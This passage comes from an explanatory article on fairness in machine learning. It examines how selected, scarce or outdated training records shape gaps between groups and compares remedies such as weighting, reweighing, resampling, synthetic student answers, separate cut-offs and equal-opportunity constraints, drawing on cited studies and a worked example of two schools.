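Changing the sample reduces the accuracy gap from 15 points to the historical 5, but can't reduce it further. The model's only input is the school, so there are four possible pairs of predictions. Two give a gap of 5 points and two give 15. A gap below 5 points would require better features.

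The developer's estimate of the selection factor doesn't have to be exact here, because dividing the weight of failing files by any number above 1.06 raises School B's pass rate above one-half. But a poor estimate would leave the probabilities wrong, and a model with more features would then misclassify some pupils near the cut-off.

Weighting also requires some records of every kind. If the office had thrown away all of School B's passing files, no weight could replace them, and having very few is nearly as bad. Suppose the office kept all 450 failing files and a random 1% of the 550 passing ones. On average, five or six passing files would remain, each counting as 100. But 36% of the time there would be four or fewer, and the weighted model would still predict "fail".

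### Weights that equalise outcomes

Fairness toolkits usually offer a different method with a similar name. Reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012, ignores selection rates and gives each record a weight based on its group and outcome:

weight = (group's share of records × outcome's share of records) / share of records with both

After weighting, every group has the same outcome rate. The method therefore removes a disparity from the training data whether it came from selection or from the population. The difference matters for the two schools:

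| Treatment of the selected files | Accuracy A / B, Δ = 1.3 | Accuracy A / B, Δ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% / 45% | 60% / 45% |
| Ten times as many files, selected the same way | 60% / 45% | 60% / 45% |
| Failing files weighted by 1/Δ | 60% / 55% | 60% / 55% |
| Reweighing | 60% / 55% | 40% / 45% |

When Δ is 1.3, 51.0% of all the files are passes. Reweighing gives both schools that pass rate, so the model predicts "pass" for everyone. When Δ is 1.4, 49.1% of the files are passes, and the model predicts "fail" for everyone. The gap shrinks to 5 points in both cases, but at 1.4 the model is right about fewer pupils than it was before reweighing.

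Zhioua and colleagues tried reweighing on their altered data, in which 90% of men and 10% of women had the positive outcome. With reweighing, the gaps shrank towards zero as the training set grew, instead of widening, though the effect was weaker with small training sets. Reweighing also kept the gaps close to zero when one group supplied almost none of the records. GerryFair, a second method that adds fairness constraints during training, worked only when both groups were well represented, and it increased the disparity when one was very scarce. The researchers warn generally that common remedies fail for underrepresented groups, which fits their GerryFair results better than their reweighing results.

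### Collecting more records from one group

Zhioua and colleagues used the Dutch census to test what happens when a developer collects more data. They trained models on samples of 100 men and from 2 to 100 women, drawing 50 samples at each size. When they added women at random, the gap between men and women widened on overall error and every other measure except AUC, which reflects how well a model ranks people with the outcome above people without it. Keeping 100 women and adding men had the same effect.

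As the groups became more balanced, sex contributed more to the predictions. The scarcity view predicts the opposite, but this result fits the earlier finding that small samples can hide a disparity.

Adding only women with the positive outcome narrowed the gap. This is outcome-dependent selection in women's favour, since nearly every woman in the final training set had the positive outcome. Sex contributed more to the predictions in this version too, presumably because being a woman now predicted that outcome. The remedy offsets a real pattern with an artificial one, so adding too many such records could reverse the gap.

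The scarcity view does better with the English learners' test answers. Wang and colleagues attributed amplification to a shortage of top-scoring answers from these students, and their remedy, BRIDGE, generates new ones. A language model takes the scientific content of another student's top-scoring answer and rewrites it in the style of a real English learner's answer. A second model discards results that don't look like a student's work. For each of the five questions, they added 20 of these answers to the training set. They compared the effect with adding 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners, or 20 copies of the ones already there:

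| Question | Amplification with nothing added (points) | 20 real answers | 20 synthetic answers | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | −0.14 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| Average | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.17 |

The synthetic answers did about as well as real ones. Their apparent advantage was mostly smaller than the variation between training runs, except on question 5. Nothing helped on question 4, and overall accuracy changed by at most about 0.2 points.

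The copies are a useful control. Adding top-scoring answers of any kind raises English learners' recorded rate of top scores, which alone might narrow the predicted gap. Copies raise that rate just as much, but they barely changed the average. New answers therefore probably helped by showing the model more of the ways English learners write good answers, although the difference between real answers and copies is small. Nobody marked the synthetic answers, which received the top score automatically. The method also assumes that content and style can be separated, which may not hold where a test also assesses writing.

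An underrepresented group is not always the one that needs more records. *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How* (Cock, Bilal and colleagues, 2023) examines models that identify struggling students in a university mathematics course and a school science game. The groups affected by bias were not necessarily the underrepresented ones. Duplicating records by combinations of attributes, or by patterns of study behaviour, could still reduce the biases.

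### Using older records

A developer who has too few records can often add older ones from the archive, but these may show a pattern that no longer holds. Suppose a developer has 101 recent records from School B, where 55% of pupils now pass, and 400 older ones. A model trained on only the recent records has a 16% chance of wrongly predicting "fail" for the school. Adding the older records lowers that chance to 12% if the pass rate used to be 52%, but raises it to 60% if the rate used to be 48%.

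In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in simulations and real student records. In the simulations, they trained models on more and more past periods and tested them on the latest one. When nothing had changed over time, extra history helped a little at first and then made no difference. Extra history did no harm when the mix of features had changed, but it eventually made the model worse when the link between features and outcome had changed. If the link had changed for only one group, AUC fell for that group and rose for the other, so the gap between them widened.

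The real records covered 1,307,789 students who entered 23 American community colleges between 2010 and 2021. The researchers trained models to predict whether students would return for a second year and tested them on the 2021 entrants. Adding older data improved predictions steadily but modestly at some colleges, made little difference at others, and at the rest helped at first and then made predictions worse. The researchers also compared AUC between four groups of students defined by gender and minority status. The gaps in AUC tended to be larger where the link between students' features and whether they returned had changed by different amounts for different groups, but were not associated with unequal changes in the features themselves. No group did worst at every college, so a college can't assume which students older records will disadvantage.

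### Changing the mix of groups

Developers can also change each group's share of the training data while keeping the total size the same. Jeong, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?* with models that predict whether a student will be in the top half in ninth-grade mathematics. They used one data set of about 3,000 American students and another of more than 20,000, and compared white and Asian students with Black, Hispanic and Native American students.

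In the larger set, a random forest that didn't use race was right for 75% of each group, so there was no accuracy gap to remove. But it wrongly predicted a low result for 37% of the high-performing Black, Hispanic and Native American students, compared with 21% of the high-performing white and Asian students. It wrongly predicted a high result for 18% of the low-performing students in the first group and 30% in the second.

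Jeong and colleagues then varied the share of Black, Hispanic and Native American students in the training data from zero to 100%. Accuracy for each group changed by no more than 5 points. But in the larger data set, as the share rose, false-positive rates fell from about 40% to 10% and false-negative rates rose from about 20% to 50%. The gaps in these rates were smallest when the training set contained only white and Asian students, though a balanced set made accuracy more equal.

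The odds rule roughly explains this. In the larger set, 57% of white and Asian students were in the top half, compared with 38% of other students. Replacing all the white and Asian students' records with those of other students therefore divides the training set's odds of a high result by about 2.2, which makes the model less likely to predict a high result for any student. The models trained on different mixes ranked students almost identically and differed mainly in their cut-offs, so a developer could get much the same result by training on everyone and lowering the cut-off. This would keep the records that made the model more accurate for Black, Hispanic and Native American students.

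No mix closed the gaps. Jeong and colleagues also dropped enough low-performing students from the disadvantaged group to equalise outcome rates. This reduced the false-positive gap from 12.8 points to 9.7 and the false-negative gap from 16.2 to 11.4. Removing the five features that best predicted race, including family income and first language, reduced the gaps to 7.4 and 11.0 with almost no loss of accuracy. As in the New York bail data, the features accounted for much of the disparity.

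Resampling is also unpredictable from one problem to the next. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, worked on four problems in which an organisation could help only a limited number of cases:

- mental health outreach to people at risk of jail in Kansas
- inspections of dangerous housing in San Jose
- support for pupils likely to leave school in El Salvador
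- help for American school projects that might miss their crowdfunding targets

The fairness measure was recall, the share of cases needing help that the model put on its list. In models chosen only for accuracy, recall differed between groups by 30% to 100%.

Six resampling strategies changed the mix of groups, the outcome rates within groups, or both, and the models were tested on later periods. Many of the strategies narrowed the disparity in the crowdfunding and El Salvador problems, but none produced fair results in the other two problems. One strategy set an even split of outcomes in the disadvantaged group and left the other group unchanged. Its results ranged from almost no effect to large disparities in either direction, and in the crowdfunding problem it led the model to select nobody from the disadvantaged group.

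Each strategy worked about equally well whether Lamba and colleagues duplicated records or dropped them. The amount of training data therefore seems to have mattered little in these problems, which is evidence against scarcity as the main cause.

Setting a separate cut-off for each group removed most or all of the disparity in all four problems, with almost no loss of precision. A cut-off acts on the model's scores, so it can work whatever caused the disparity. But the organisation has to use group membership when it makes decisions, which may not be lawful, and it needs reliable outcome data to set the cut-offs. Kallus and Zhou's police example showed how a correction based on selected records can fail in the wider population.

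### Recovering the best classifier from biased records

A developer can sometimes correct for selection without knowing how strong it was. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2020) considers training data that include too few people with good outcomes from a disadvantaged group, or that wrongly record some of their outcomes as bad. Blum and Stangl prove that choosing the most accurate classifier on such data, with equal opportunity as a fairness constraint, can recover the best classifier for the unbiased population. The constraint can therefore improve accuracy on that population.

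The method works because equal opportunity compares true-positive rates. If a group loses some of its good-outcome records at random, a classifier still gets the same share of the remaining ones right, on average. The constraint is therefore still correct even though accuracy on the records is distorted. Demographic parity lacks this property because it requires equal rates of positive predictions, which change when good-outcome records are lost.

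Suppose the office discards passing files only at School B. Without a constraint, the model predicts "fail" there once Δ exceeds 1.22. Equal opportunity rules this out, because the true-positive rates would be 100% at School A and 0% at School B. The model must therefore predict the same result at both schools. "Pass" fits the files better as long as they contain more passes than failures overall, which is true up to a Δ of 2.2, or 1.35 if the office discards passing files at both schools. Beyond these limits, the constrained model predicts "fail" for everyone, and the constraint reduces accuracy. The developer needs to know only that Δ is below the limit, not its exact value.

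The result also requires that the lost or mislabelled records be a random selection of the group's good outcomes, and that the best classifier satisfy equal opportunity. If the best classifier has different true-positive rates for the two groups, the constraint will replace it with another one. Blum and Stangl also assumed a simplified population with random noise in the labels. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any population whose most accurate classifier is already fair and robust, with limits on the strength of the bias.

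Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested nine fairness methods under Blum and Stangl's model of bias, using four real data sets and a simulated one. They removed examples of the disadvantaged group from the training data, setting the rates for good and bad outcomes separately. They tried 100 combinations of rates, keeping as little as 10% of each outcome. In separate runs, they mislabelled up to 90% of the group's good outcomes as bad. They left the test data unchanged.

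Many of the methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias increased, and ordinary logistic regression was often fairer. Three methods stayed stable: reweighing, an adaptive version of it, and exponentiated gradient, which repeatedly adjusts the weights on training records to satisfy a fairness constraint. The last two used a constraint of equal false-positive and false-negative rates, which the theory supports when records are missing. However, a variant of exponentiated gradient that doesn't randomise its predictions was very unstable, so a suitable constraint is not enough to make a method stable.

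Sharma and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of reweighing, as long as some of the affected records remain. The number of training records required for this guarantee grows with the inverse square of the share kept, so keeping one record in ten requires 100 times as many. The limit is loose for the two schools, where it guarantees only that the error will be at most about 54 times that of the best model, which is already wrong for 42.5% of pupils. The experiments are better evidence for reweighing than the theorem is, but they remove records at random within each group and outcome, so they don't cover a lender who rejects applicants because of something the records leave out.

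### Restoring a pattern or changing it

These remedies have two aims. One is to restore the population's pattern in the sample, so that the model learns the historical disparity at its true size. The other is to change that pattern, so that the model treats groups more equally than it would if trained on accurate records.

| Remedy | Aim |
|---|---|
| Weighting by a known selection factor | Restore |
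| More records drawn at random | Restore |
| Leaving out outdated records | Restore the current pattern |
| BRIDGE's synthetic answers | Restore the gap in human scores |
| Equal-opportunity constraint | Restore if the best classifier already satisfies it; otherwise change |
| Reweighing to equal outcome rates | Change |
| Adding only good outcomes from one group | Change |
| Altering the racial mix | Change the cut-off for everyone |
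| Separate cut-offs for each group | Change the decisions but not the scores |

Zhioua and colleagues suggest choosing according to the task. In recognizing faces or detecting a rare disease, group membership is relevant to the prediction, and more data from a minority helps. In admissions or lending, they argue, group membership should not influence the prediction, and more data from the same population reinforces a link the developer wants to remove.

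The right repair also depends on the cause of the disparity. If School B's marking is fair, its 55% pass rate is correct and should be restored. If a harsh marker failed 50 pupils who had earned a pass, weighting School B's passing files by 1.23 would raise its pass rate to the deserved 60%, but those 50 pupils would still be labelled as fails. Weighting makes up for the wrong labels only if those pupils resemble the ones who passed, and re-marking their exams would be more reliable.

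If the school was short of teachers, a model used to decide where to send tutors should keep the difference, because removing it would direct help away from the pupils who need it. A college deciding whom to admit might reasonably give the difference less weight.
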